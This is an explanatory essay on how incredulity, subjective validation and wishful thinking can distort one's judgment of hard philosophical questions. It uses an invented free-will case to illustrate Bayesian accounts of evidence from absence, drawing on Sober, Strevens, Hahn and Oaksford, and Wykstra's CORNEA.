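# Failing to see an answer, subjective validation and wishful thinking: errors in judging one's own reasoning about hard questions

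## What can go wrong when you judge your own reasoning?

People often judge an answer to an unresolved question by whether they can see how it could be true, whether it feels right, or whether they want it to be true. Each of these habits can lead to an error. The argument from incredulity means concluding that a claim is false because one cannot see how it could be true. Subjective validation means accepting a statement as correct because it has personal meaning or fits what one already believes. Wishful thinking means believing something, or thinking it more likely, because one wants it to be true. Philosophers study these habits as questions about evidence, and psychologists study how often people fall into them. Being unable to see how an answer could be true, or feeling that it is right, is sometimes good evidence, but it is hard to know when.

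### An evening on free will

In an invented case, Hannah told other people a friend's secret last spring, and the friendship ended. One evening she considers whether free will is compatible with determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) defines determinism roughly as the claim that facts about the past, together with the laws of nature, settle everything that happens, including everything people choose and do. Free will is harder to define, but most philosophers in the debate use the term to mean the control a person needs to be responsible for what she does. Compatibilists hold that people could have this control even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny it.

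By midnight Hannah cannot see how the compatibilists could be right. If the past and the laws of nature fixed what she would tell and to whom, she doesn't see how she had any control. She has also met what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) calls the Classical Incompatibilist Argument. Someone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise, but if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than she actually does. So if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will. This feels exactly right to her. She would also like the argument to be sound. She takes determinism for granted and thinks that nobody deserves blame for what she did not do freely, so if the argument is sound, she could conclude that she is not to blame.

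She goes to bed convinced that compatibilism is false. Perhaps it is. But her conviction rests on three quite different things.

Hannah's inability to see how compatibilism could be true supports her conclusion that it is false only if she adds a premise. Bebbington's *I Don't Believe It!* (2021) gives that premise as the claim that if something is true, I should be able to imagine how it is true. Premises of this kind are sometimes reasonable. The Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* gives the example of someone who concludes that she was not adopted because she would know by now if she had been. Her reasoning is sensible, though it is not proof. Hannah's premise is reasonable only if one evening would be enough for her to work out how free will and determinism fit together, if they are compatible. But compatibilists have been revising their own accounts of how the two fit together since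 Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century.

Because the argument feels right to her, she is at risk of subjective validation, the tendency that makes readers recognise themselves in a horoscope written for anybody. The argument matches how choosing seems from the inside and the story she already tells herself about last spring. She might feel that match whether or not both premises are true. For example, many people reason that if there are already truths about what they will do tomorrow, they must do it, and so have no free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this fatalist reasoning as having "a powerful intuitive grip", but philosophers generally agree that it is a mistake, because the fact that someone will do something doesn't mean she is unable to do anything else.

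Wishful thinking differs from the other errors because hardly anyone would offer a wish as a reason. Hannah would never list feeling better among her premises. If the wish affects her belief, it does so by making the argument look stronger than it is or by leading her to stop looking for objections early.

The errors often occur together, but one can occur without another. A judge who has spent thirty years sending people to prison may dread incompatibilism and still be unable to see how it could be wrong. A student with nothing to excuse may find the argument compelling because it echoes a novel she loves. Someone in Hannah's position might gradually accept incompatibilism out of guilt while admitting that she can imagine how a compatibilist would reply.

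### Why nobody corrects her

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and you have to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs five cents. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the intuitive wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Many intelligent people skip this check even though it takes only a few seconds, and Hannah doesn't have a check like it.

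In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers attributes much of the disagreement among philosophers to their methods. Proof in mathematics, and observation and experiment in the natural sciences, can compel agreement. Philosophers rely on argument, and an opponent can usually deny one of the premises without much difficulty. By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved around ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set them in 1900 and partly solved seven, whereas none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had led to universal agreement.

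Philosophers also disagree about free will. In a 2020 survey reported on PhilPeople's page *Free will*, 59% of the 1,758 respondents to this question accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Another 19% favoured libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false, and 11% held that there is no free will. The page's comparison with a similar survey from 2009 shows that compatibilism's share rose by less than four percentage points. The 2026 paper *Are Philosophers Absurd?* also criticises the lack of convergence in philosophy, and adds that philosophers are very reluctant to take one another's findings for granted. So Hannah can look up what most philosophers think about free will, but she cannot look up a settled answer as she could the boiling point of ethanol.

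Someone who can't test her reasoning also gets no feedback on it. Kahneman and Klein came from rival schools, one sceptical of expert intuition and the other impressed by it, but they agreed that intuition can be trusted only if the surroundings contain regular, valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care who sense an infection before the blood test comes back positive meet both conditions. Someone who senses that an argument about free will is sound may never find out whether she was right, so she cannot learn which of her feelings to trust. Examining the feeling more closely won't help, because Kahneman and Klein found "no subjective marker" that separates correct intuitions from the products of a poor rule of thumb. The feeling may persist even after feedback. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli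 army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

So Hannah has to check her own reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that reasoning about moral and philosophical questions is especially prone to bias. People care a great deal about the answers, they rarely get straightforward evidence that they are wrong, and a long argument has many points where a preference can sway their judgment of what is plausible. In the paper's example, Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who cannot count change should not be selling newspapers, that his papers were wet last week, and that everyone keeps such money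 anyway. If she had seen another customer keep the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong. Dana is rationalizing, which means seeking justifications for a conclusion that one already holds or favours for other reasons. Her wish to keep the money led her to the conclusion and also made her less strict in judging the reasons for it.

### How strong is a piece of evidence?

A precise definition of evidence helps in judging how strong Hannah's three facts are. An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, an introduction to the subject, defines the strength of the evidence as the ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio.

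Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives an example with a medical test. Suppose that for every sick patient in some group there are four healthy ones. The odds that a given patient is sick are then 1:4, which is the same as a probability of one in five, or 20%. Because this is the figure before anyone has seen a test result, it is the prior probability. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and for 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

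new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds = 3 × (1:4) = 3:4

Odds of 3:4 are a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 20 are sick and 18 of those test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those test positive, so 18 of the 42 positive results belong to sick people. A positive result is evidence of illness, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy. If the test also came back positive for 90% of healthy patients, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would not be evidence of illness.

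The same test applies to Hannah's wish. She wants an excuse because of what she did to her friend, and she would want it just as much if compatibilism were true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 or very nearly 1. A wish can be evidence when it affects the outcome, as when a runner's desire to win makes her train harder, but Hannah's wish has no effect on whether incompatibilism is true. Her failure to see how compatibilism could be true is stronger evidence against it the more likely she would have been to see how if it were true. Her feeling that an argument is right is some evidence if sound arguments give her that feeling more often than unsound ones do, but she has no track record on this subject to check.

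Applying the rule here is odd because patients are sometimes sick and sometimes well, while compatibilism does not vary, and if it is true it could hardly have been false. The probabilities therefore have to describe Hannah's position. Among claims that look to someone like her as this one does, one probability is how often she would fail to see how a true claim could be true, and the other is how often this would happen with a false claim. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the estimates are rough. She should still compare them, because doing so stops her from asking only how well her experience fits the answer she prefers.

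### Wishful thinking and its neighbours

Even if Hannah is wrong in the direction that suits her, her wish may not be the cause. In *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007), Krizan and Windschitl distinguish wishful thinking, which they prefer to call desirability bias, from things that resemble it.

A person is overoptimistic if she thinks a welcome outcome is more likely, or an unwelcome one less likely, than the facts warrant, whatever the cause. She may underestimate her risk of a disease because nobody has told her what makes people vulnerable to it. To show wishful thinking, a researcher therefore has to vary how much people want an outcome and see whether their expectations change. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only studies that did this, and found the evidence thinner and more mixed than the idea's popularity would suggest.

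Motivated reasoning is any influence of goals or wishes on how a person seeks, weighs or recalls evidence, and wishful thinking is one possible result. Hannah might read nothing but incompatibilists for a month, which would be motivated reasoning, and find them so unpersuasive that she ends up no surer than before. Krizan and Windschitl consider the evidence for motivated reasoning in general compelling, but they suggest that predictions might be partly protected from it by what they call a verifiability constraint. People who make a prediction often know that events will show whether they were right, and the prospect of being caught out or disappointed restrains them. Krizan and Windschitl are writing about expectations of the future, so applying the point to philosophy is an extrapolation, but it suggests that Hannah lacks this protection, because no event will show whether she is right.

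### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The next morning a colleague asks Hannah how the evening went. If she says "I have found no answer", she is reporting on her own search, and she can be completely confident about that. If she says "There is no answer", she is making a claim about the question itself, for instance that it is confused or that there is no fact for an answer to match. If she says "Compatibilism is false", she is assuming that the question has an answer and ruling out one candidate. Someone who is tired of a problem can slide from the first statement to either of the others without noticing, though she cannot consistently hold both of those. The 2020 survey had separate options for the first two. According to PhilPeople's figures, 4.6% of respondents were agnostic or undecided about free will, and only 1% answered that there is no fact of the matter.

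Ruling out compatibilism would not establish incompatibilism, its best-known rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third position, impossibilism, which holds that creatures like us could not have free will whether determinism is true or false. The article proposes to define compatibilism and incompatibilism so that both hold that free will is at least possible. On those definitions, they could both be wrong.

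The weakness of Hannah's grounds also doesn't show that compatibilism is true, because a weak inference can still have a true conclusion. For the same reason, compatibilism can be true even if some arguments for it fail. Earlier compatibilists tried to answer the argument that Hannah likes by analysing "she could have done otherwise" as "she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to", which can be true even if determinism is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism has a counterexample to this analysis. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, who does not know this, offers her a choice between a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have taken the blond puppy if she had wanted it, so the analysis implies that she was able to take it, even though she plainly was not.

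According to the article, the analysis "failed decisively". Compatibilism survived that failure. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt argued that a person can be morally responsible for an act even if she could not have done otherwise, and some later compatibilists dropped the requirement that the old analysis had tried to meet. Likewise, an objection to how Hannah reached incompatibilism does not count against the arguments that Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen have made for it at length.

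## When is failing to find an answer evidence against it?

Hannah spent an evening looking for a way to reconcile free will with determinism and found none. If she concludes that no such way exists, she is making an argument from ignorance, which draws a conclusion about the world from a lack of evidence or knowledge. Textbooks of informal logic usually list it as a fallacy. The name goes back to John Locke, who used it in 1690 for a debating tactic. ICAR's *Ignorance* describes the tactic as demanding that an opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one. Locke objected that not knowing of anything better does not prove the other person right.

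The usual example today is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't", which convinces hardly anyone. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" also starts from something that nobody has found or proved, but it is sensible after careful trials.

### Ghosts and drug trials

Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply to the textbooks that arguments from ignorance are ordinary probabilistic arguments, some strong and some weak. The textbook examples happen to be weak. Such arguments are deductively invalid, but that can't be the problem. *Rational argument, rational inference* points out that most everyday arguments are invalid too, while "God exists, because God exists" is valid and gives nobody a reason to believe it.

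In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) argue that the strength of an argument from missing evidence depends on the test behind it. A drug trial's sensitivity is the probability that it shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic. Its selectivity is the probability that it shows none if the drug is harmless. In an invented example, a trial has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a selectivity of 0.9, and the drug is as likely to be toxic as not. If the trial shows a toxic effect, the probability that the drug is toxic rises from 0.5 to 0.88. If it shows none, the probability that the drug is harmless rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The missing effect is therefore decent evidence that the drug is harmless, though weaker than an observed effect would be as evidence that it is toxic. Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, the positive result is the stronger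 one whenever selectivity exceeds sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. They think this is common among clinical and psychological tests.

The ghost argument is weak because nobody has a sensitive test for ghosts. A method that cannot detect ghosts cannot rule them out either, so nobody would have a disproof whether or not ghosts existed. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) adds that most people also start with a low prior probability for ghosts. Bertrand Russell's china teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to see from Earth, is an even clearer case. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) notes that people on Earth would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the lack of evidence should not change anyone's mind.

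Some logicians say that the believer in ghosts is shifting the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues think this names the weakness without explaining it. Missing evidence is sometimes a good reason for a conclusion, so a critic still has to explain, in terms of the test and the prior, why it is a poor one in the case of ghosts.

### What people find convincing

Oaksford and Hahn also tested whether people's judgments follow this pattern. Participants read short dialogues and rated how convincing the arguments in them were. They rated positive arguments higher than negative ones, arguments based on fifty tests higher than those based on one, and arguments higher when the listener in the dialogue already leaned towards the conclusion.

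The experiment covered only two topics, so Hahn and colleagues repeated it with four new ones. In one dialogue, Adam is "fairly convinced" that privatising public transport is beneficial, and Brenda tries to make him certain by citing either a non-governmental research body or a television interview with passers-by. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10. Ratings averaged 5.58 for the more reliable sources and 3.21 for the less reliable ones. The other two effects were in the predicted direction but very small. Ratings averaged 4.53 for positive arguments and 4.27 for negative ones, and 4.47 for stronger prior beliefs and 4.32 for weaker ones. The negative dialogues argued that something was not the case, for example that privatisation was not beneficial, which is quite different from reporting that a search found nothing.

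Their second experiment is closer to Hannah's situation. It also gives evidence against the suspicion that the real fallacy is to argue, as the believer in ghosts does, that something exists because nothing denies it. Seventy-two undergraduates judged arguments about a library catalogue, a train timetable, a patient's medical notes and a newspaper archive. For the archive, the argument of this form was that a secret treaty exists because no article denies it. Arguments of this form averaged 3.36 across the four topics. That is reliably above 0, but this is a weak test because 0 is the bottom of the scale. The library results are more telling, because they show that this form can be the better of the two. Students gave 6.16 to the inference that a book is on the shelf because the catalogue does not say it is missing, and only 4.0 to the inference that it is missing because the catalogue does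 not say it is there.

### Would the search have found it?

Hahn and colleagues explain such differences by epistemic closure, the extent to which a source or search would have turned something up if it were there. If the timetable for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. Closure comes in degrees. Suppose you ask the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and she says he hasn't said he isn't. You have learned nothing if nobody has answered her email yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence that he is coming should grow with the number of replies.

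In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) used a formula in which a source can affirm a claim, deny it or not mention it. Silence counts against the claim if the source is more likely to stay silent when the claim is false than when it is true. They gave 95 students a fictional application from James Driver to study mathematics. Some students then read a reference whose only content was that James was punctual and did his best to look smart. Their ratings of James fell when his mathematics teacher had written it, but did not change reliably when the author was a tutor who met him once a term, because such a tutor might well not know whether James was good at mathematics. Similarly, Young and colleagues found that 325 people who read about a politician ignoring a question drew stronger conclusions when she was the finance minister than when she was a junior member of parliament.

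People can therefore take account of closure when they learn from a story who was in a position to know what. Hannah has no such story and must judge how complete her own search was, which is a different skill.

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some cogent arguments from ignorance do not need closure, the principle that "if p were true, then p would be known to be true". The presumption of innocence seems to be an example. A court acquits a defendant because the prosecution has not proved her guilt, even if nobody thinks that proof would certainly have been found had she been guilty.

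The logician Irving Copi held that arguing from ignorance is a fallacy everywhere except in a court of law, and Gerald Massey replied that Copi had confused innocence with legal innocence. *Arguments from Ignorance and the Presumption of Ignorance* defends Copi, but Massey's distinction is useful either way. A verdict of not guilty settles how the state may treat the defendant, and it can be fully justified even if she probably did it. In the same way, Hannah's colleague might say that nobody should be punished until someone has shown that they were in control of what they did. That could be a good argument for leniency, but it wouldn't change the probability that compatibilism is true. So the objection succeeds for conclusions about what to do. Hannah's conclusion is about what is true, and to support it she needs to know how likely her search was to find an answer if there was one.

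### One failed search

Call the chance of finding s. It is the probability that a search would turn up an answer if there were one. Call f the probability that the searcher would seem to find an answer if there were none. For Hannah, an answer is an account of how free will and determinism fit together, and there is one if compatibilism is true. If there is an answer, her search fails with probability 1 − s. If there is none, it fails with probability 1 − f. The likelihood ratio of a failed search is therefore

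(1 − s)/(1 − f)

In the language of drug trials, s is the sensitivity and 1 − f is the selectivity.

Suppose that Hannah never mistakes a bad account for a good one, so f = 0, and that she starts the evening with a probability of 0.5 for compatibilism. If one evening has only a 5% chance of success, the ratio is 0.95, and her probability should fall to 0.95/1.95, or 0.49. If it has a 90% chance, the ratio is 0.1, and her probability should fall to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09. Failing might feel the same to her in both cases.

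In philosophy f, the chance of seeming to find an answer when there isn't one, is unlikely to be zero. The old compatibilist analysis of "she could have done otherwise" looked like an answer to people who knew the subject well, and it failed. Suppose s, the chance of seeming to find an answer if compatibilism is true, is 0.5. With f = 0, a failed search lowers Hannah's credence in compatibilism from 0.5 to 0.33. With f = 0.4, it lowers it only to 0.45. Someone who is easily satisfied by bad accounts would often seem to succeed even if compatibilism were false, so her failure is weaker evidence against it. If f equals s, she is equally likely to fail whether or not compatibilism is true, so she learns nothing from failing.

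Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, illustrates the conditions with a cabin in the snow. Seeing no bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear came by, provided that tracks are more likely if a bear came than if none did. A person who never looked outside has no such evidence, because she would have seen no tracks either way. The same is true if a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. Stephen Wykstra's condition CORNEA, from the philosophy of religion, is based on the same idea. Under CORNEA, not seeing something is evidence that it is absent only if it is reasonable to believe that things would look different if it were there.

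If finding something would have raised your confidence in a claim, failing to find it must lower your confidence, if only slightly. Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* describes a notorious violation of this rule. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, testified about the danger of sabotage by Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. But acts of sabotage would have alarmed him too, and the absence of sabotage was more probable if there were no saboteurs. A philosopher makes the same mistake if she takes every failure to explain her view as a sign that it is profound, unless finding an explanation would have lowered her confidence.

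### Why further failures can stop counting

Suppose Hannah tries again the next evening, and the one after. If there is an answer and each attempt independently has the same chance s of finding it, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − s)^n. Under this assumption, even weak searches add up. With s = 0.05, about 45 failures are as strong evidence against an answer as a single failure with s = 0.9.

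But her attempts are not independent. If the account she is looking for depends on a concept she has never met, all of them will fail for the same reason. Let r be the probability that the answer lies within her reach, if there is one, and let s now be the chance that a single attempt finds an answer that is within reach. With probability 1 − r the answer is out of reach and every attempt fails. With probability r it is within reach, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^n. So if there is an answer, the probability of n failures is

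(1 − r) + r(1 − s)^n

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the expression never falls below 1 − r. If f = 0, failure is certain when there is no answer, so the expression is also the likelihood ratio. With r = 0.3 and a prior of 0.5, the ratio stays above 0.7 however often Hannah fails, and her probability for compatibilism cannot fall below 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. The table uses s = 0.5.

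| Failures in a row | Probability of an answer if it would certainly be within reach (r = 1) | Probability of an answer if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.41 |

The total hides the largest change in the last column. Before she starts, Hannah gives 0.5 to there being no answer, 0.35 to an answer beyond her reach and 0.15 to an answer within it. After many failures, these become roughly 0.59, 0.41 and zero. She has learned a lot about her own reach but little about free will. Warren's reasoning had a little merit for the same reason. The quiet made it more likely that any saboteurs were disciplined and waiting, but less likely that there were any.

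Palaeontologists had a similar experience with the coelacanth. They knew this fish only from old fossils, and they believed it had died out in the Cretaceous because it was missing from later rocks. In 1938 someone caught a living one near the coast of South Africa. Searching more of the same rocks would not have shown them that the fish had survived.

To get below the floor, Hannah needs a search that could find an answer hers could not. Other people's failures help only to the extent that those people could have found answers she would miss. Ten colleagues who learned the subject from the same books may all lack the same concept, in which case their ten failures provide little more evidence than one.

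### Sober, Strevens and the missing fossil

The popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" seems to rule out all of these calculations. Statisticians wear it on T-shirts, and Stephens quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then the US Secretary of Defense, using it in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. He relied on the law of likelihood, the rule that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. If a discovery is more probable on one hypothesis than on its rival, then not making it is more probable on the rival, because the probabilities of finding and not finding add up to 1 on each hypothesis. Sober read the slogan charitably as meaning that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence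 of absence.

His example is an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species, to test whether the species have a common ancestor. Suppose that an intermediate form must have existed if they do, and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't. Suppose also that the expedition has a 1% chance of finding a fossil of the form if it existed. (Both percentages are invented.) Finding a fossil then has a probability of 0.01 with a common ancestor and 0.001 without one, so it favours common ancestry by a factor of 10. Finding nothing has a probability of 0.99 with a common ancestor and 0.999 without one. The ratio is about 0.99, so finding nothing is evidence against common ancestry, but the evidence is negligible.

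Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, accepts Sober's argument about the direction of the evidence but interprets the T-shirt slogan differently, as saying that absence of evidence is typically not objective evidence of absence. Evidence is objective, in his sense, to the extent that investigators agree on the likelihood ratio. Everyone agrees that an expedition will find no fossil of a creature that never existed. But the probability that it will miss a creature that did exist depends on where the creature lived, how it died, whether any remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists who make different guesses about these matters will get different ratios from the same failure to find a fossil.

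Finding a fossil doesn't raise this difficulty, even though the same guesses affect how probable a find was. If the question is whether the intermediate form existed, a find shows that it did. If the question is whether the two species share an ancestor, the guesses cancel out when we divide the likelihood of a find given a shared ancestor by its likelihood without one. Each likelihood is the probability that the form existed multiplied by the probability of finding its fossil if it did, and the second factor is about the same in both. The guesses don't cancel when the search fails, as the invented figures show.

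| Chance of finding a fossil if the form existed | Likelihood ratio for common ancestry if the expedition finds one | Likelihood ratio if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |

Scientists who disagree about the first column can still agree on what finding a fossil would show. If no fossil is found, they agree only that this counts against common ancestry to some degree. Strevens thinks this agreement is "worthless" without some agreement on the degree, because nobody can tell whether the form probably never existed or the expedition has not looked nearly hard enough.

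Strevens admits that, on this reading, no amount of fruitless searching would be scientific evidence that something does not exist, unless someone had searched everywhere it could be. He calls this "a rather extreme doctrine" and explains that he is interpreting the T-shirt, not defending it.

### When nobody can estimate the chance of finding

For Hannah, the difference between Sober and Strevens matters because nobody knows her s. Sober's "very weak" fits fossils, where s is small because most creatures leave none. She can't assume s is small for an evening's thought. If s might be anything from 0.05 to 0.9, her probability for compatibilism might be anything from 0.49 down to 0.09, and she can't use the law of likelihood to choose a value in that range.

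Hannah can average over the possible values of s. If she thinks that 0.05 and 0.9 are equally likely, her chance of failing if there is an answer is halfway between 0.95 and 0.1, or 0.525, and her probability should fall to 0.34. (The formula with r is an average of this kind, over a chance of s and a chance of zero.) This is a reasonable way for one person to manage her own beliefs. But a colleague who thinks that 0.05 is much more likely than 0.9 will end up close to 0.49, and neither of them can show that the other has made a mistake. This is the subjectivity that worries Strevens's statisticians. Hannah may let her failure influence what she believes, but if she tells her colleague "I looked and found nothing", he has no reason to give it the weight that she does.

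But they do not have to agree on an exact figure. If both accept that s was at least 0.6 and that f was zero, then anyone who started from 0.5 should finish at 0.29 or lower. The woman who infers that she was not adopted, because she would know by now, can defend such a minimum by pointing to relatives who talk too much and to papers she has seen. Hannah has no comparable reason to think that one evening was long enough.

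Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that failing to find something can be worth taking seriously even when finding it was never likely. His example is the debate over when plate tectonics began. Some geologists think that certain rocks form only where one plate slides beneath another. Because these rocks are missing from the record before about a billion years ago, they infer that the present episode of plate tectonics began no earlier than that. Others reply that older examples existed but have since been destroyed. Brewer defends the inference because it gives geologists something to investigate, such as whether erosion really would have removed every trace. That is a reason to adopt the conclusion as a working assumption, but not to believe it. Research into how rocks survive can, however, replace guesses about s with estimates that both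 sides accept, and nobody yet has such estimates for free will.

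## How can you tell whether you would have seen the answer?

Philosophers of religion have argued closely about this question because a well-known argument against the existence of God depends on it. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn burned so badly in a forest fire that it suffers for days before it dies. He held that God, meaning an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being, would allow this suffering only if it was necessary for some greater good or to prevent something as bad or worse. On this view, if the suffering has no such justification, God does not exist.

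Rowe's case that there is none starts from what people can see. Wykstra and Perrine (2012), in *Foundations of Skeptical Theism*, divide it into three steps:

1. However hard we look, we see no good that would justify God in allowing the fawn's suffering.
2. So it appears that there is no such good.
3. So there probably is none.

The usual explanations of suffering don't seem to fit. The fawn did not cause the fire through misuse of free will, and days of pain will not improve its character. Rowe did not claim to have a proof, and he allowed that someone with strong independent evidence for God could reasonably conclude that the suffering serves a good nobody can see.

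Stephen Wykstra named this kind of reasoning the noseeum inference: we "no see 'um", so they aren't there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, he took the name from an insect that is usually too small to see but leaves a nasty welt.

### The needle on the floor

Wykstra objects to the step from 1 to 2. Suppose your doctor drops a hypodermic needle, picks it up, looks it over carefully and is about to use it on you. When you protest, he says that he can see no viruses on it, so it appears that there are none, so there probably are none. The doctor isn't even entitled to say that the needle appears free of viruses, because it would look the same to him if it were covered in them.

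Wykstra's principle CORNEA, the "Condition of ReasoNable Epistemic Access", generalises this. Under its later form, a person may claim that new evidence E is levering evidence for a hypothesis H only if she can reasonably believe that E would likely be different if H were false. Levering evidence is, roughly, strong enough to move someone from neutrality to belief. Wykstra and Perrine distinguish CORNEA from a principle behind it, CORE, under which E is levering evidence for H only if E would in fact likely be different if H were false, whatever anyone has reason to believe.

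Someone can meet CORE's condition without meeting CORNEA's. Hannah's evening of thought may have been so thorough that she would almost certainly have found a way to reconcile free will with determinism if there were one. She would then meet CORE's condition. But if she has no reason to think her search was that thorough, she doesn't meet CORNEA's, and she isn't entitled to treat her failure to find a way as strong evidence that there isn't one.

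### From .5 to .99

Wykstra and Perrine represent belief as a probability of about .99 or higher, disbelief as .01 or lower, and complete neutrality as about .5. Levering evidence is evidence that could, by itself, properly take someone from neutrality to belief. This is not an unusually high standard. If a colleague tells you he has three children, you reasonably go from having no idea to believing it.

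Much evidence is weaker. If a careless poker dealer lets you see that your next card is red, the probability that it is the Jack of Hearts doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. That is evidence for the Jack of Hearts, but not enough to justify believing that you will get it. CORNEA does not apply to such weak evidence, so an observation that fails its test may still be weak evidence. In 1984 Wykstra wrote that the world's suffering was not even weak evidence against God, but he later called that claim "reckless".

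Wykstra and Perrine read the conditional "if H were false, E would likely be different" as a statement about probability:

P(E | not-H) < .5

This means that the probability of getting E if H is false is below .5. For the doctor, H is the claim that the needle has no viruses on it, and E is his seeing none. If there are viruses, he will almost certainly still see none, so he fails the test.

Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, uses Bayes' rule to show that all levering evidence must pass this test. But Bayes' rule implies a much stricter requirement. Raising a probability from .5 to .99 means moving from even odds to odds of 99:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least 99, so P(E | not-H) cannot be higher than about .01. For Hannah's failure to take her from neutrality to believing that there is no answer, her search must have had at least a 99% chance of finding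 one if there was one. If it had only a 51% chance, she would pass the test, but her probability that there is no answer would rise only to about .67.

Perrine also discusses an objection by Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose the doctor rolls a three on a die, then argues from the combined fact that he sees no viruses and rolled a three. If the needle is contaminated, the probability of both is only about one in six, so he now passes the test. Perrine replies that CORNEA states a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, so passing it doesn't make the doctor's reasoning good. That is a fair defence of the principle, but the objection still matters to anyone who wants to use it as a test. Lowering the threshold to .01 would not help, because the doctor could roll three dice. The roll is no evidence about the needle because it is equally likely whether the needle is contaminated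 or clean, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. It is therefore safer to compare the probability of the evidence if the needle is contaminated with its probability if the needle is clean than to check only whether the first is small.

### Would we see God's reasons?

To refute Rowe using CORNEA, Wykstra also has to argue that we would probably fail to see the good that justifies the fawn's suffering even if it existed. He compares us to a one-month-old infant, who cannot understand its parents' plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the more intelligent and capable parents are, the more they plan for goods far in their child's future, and God would be the extreme case of such a parent.

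Rowe drew a different lesson from the comparison with parents, arguing that good parents who cannot explain to a child why it has to suffer at least try to comfort it. Many people suffer without any explanation or sense that God is with them, which Rowe thought we should not expect if God existed. Wykstra's allies reply that God's silence may also serve some good that we cannot see.

Both sides are therefore estimating the probability that we would see no justification if there were one, and their estimates depend on what they think God would be like. CORNEA identifies this probability as the relevant one but doesn't give its value.

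### Are the known reasons a fair sample?

Rowe also gave an argument that doesn't rely on appearances. None of the goods we know of would justify the fawn's suffering, so probably no good would. This is ordinary induction from a sample. A gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper and seen none flower in early spring can reasonably infer that hot peppers don't flower then, but a gardener who has grown only habaneros can't.

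Michael Bergmann replies that we have no good reason to treat the goods we know of as representative of all possible goods. He says the same about the evils we know of, and about the connections we know of between goods and the evils they might require. Nobody drew the known goods at random from all possible goods, and nobody knows what share of the total they make up. Bergmann claims only that we can't tell whether the sample is misleading.

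His point about connections matters because a person may know the right reason and fail to see that it applies. A chess novice knows that a grandmaster is trying to win, but she may not see how a particular move helps, and it may look like a blunder. If she goes through every purpose she can think of and wrongly concludes that the move has none, she may have considered the right purpose and failed to see how the move served it.

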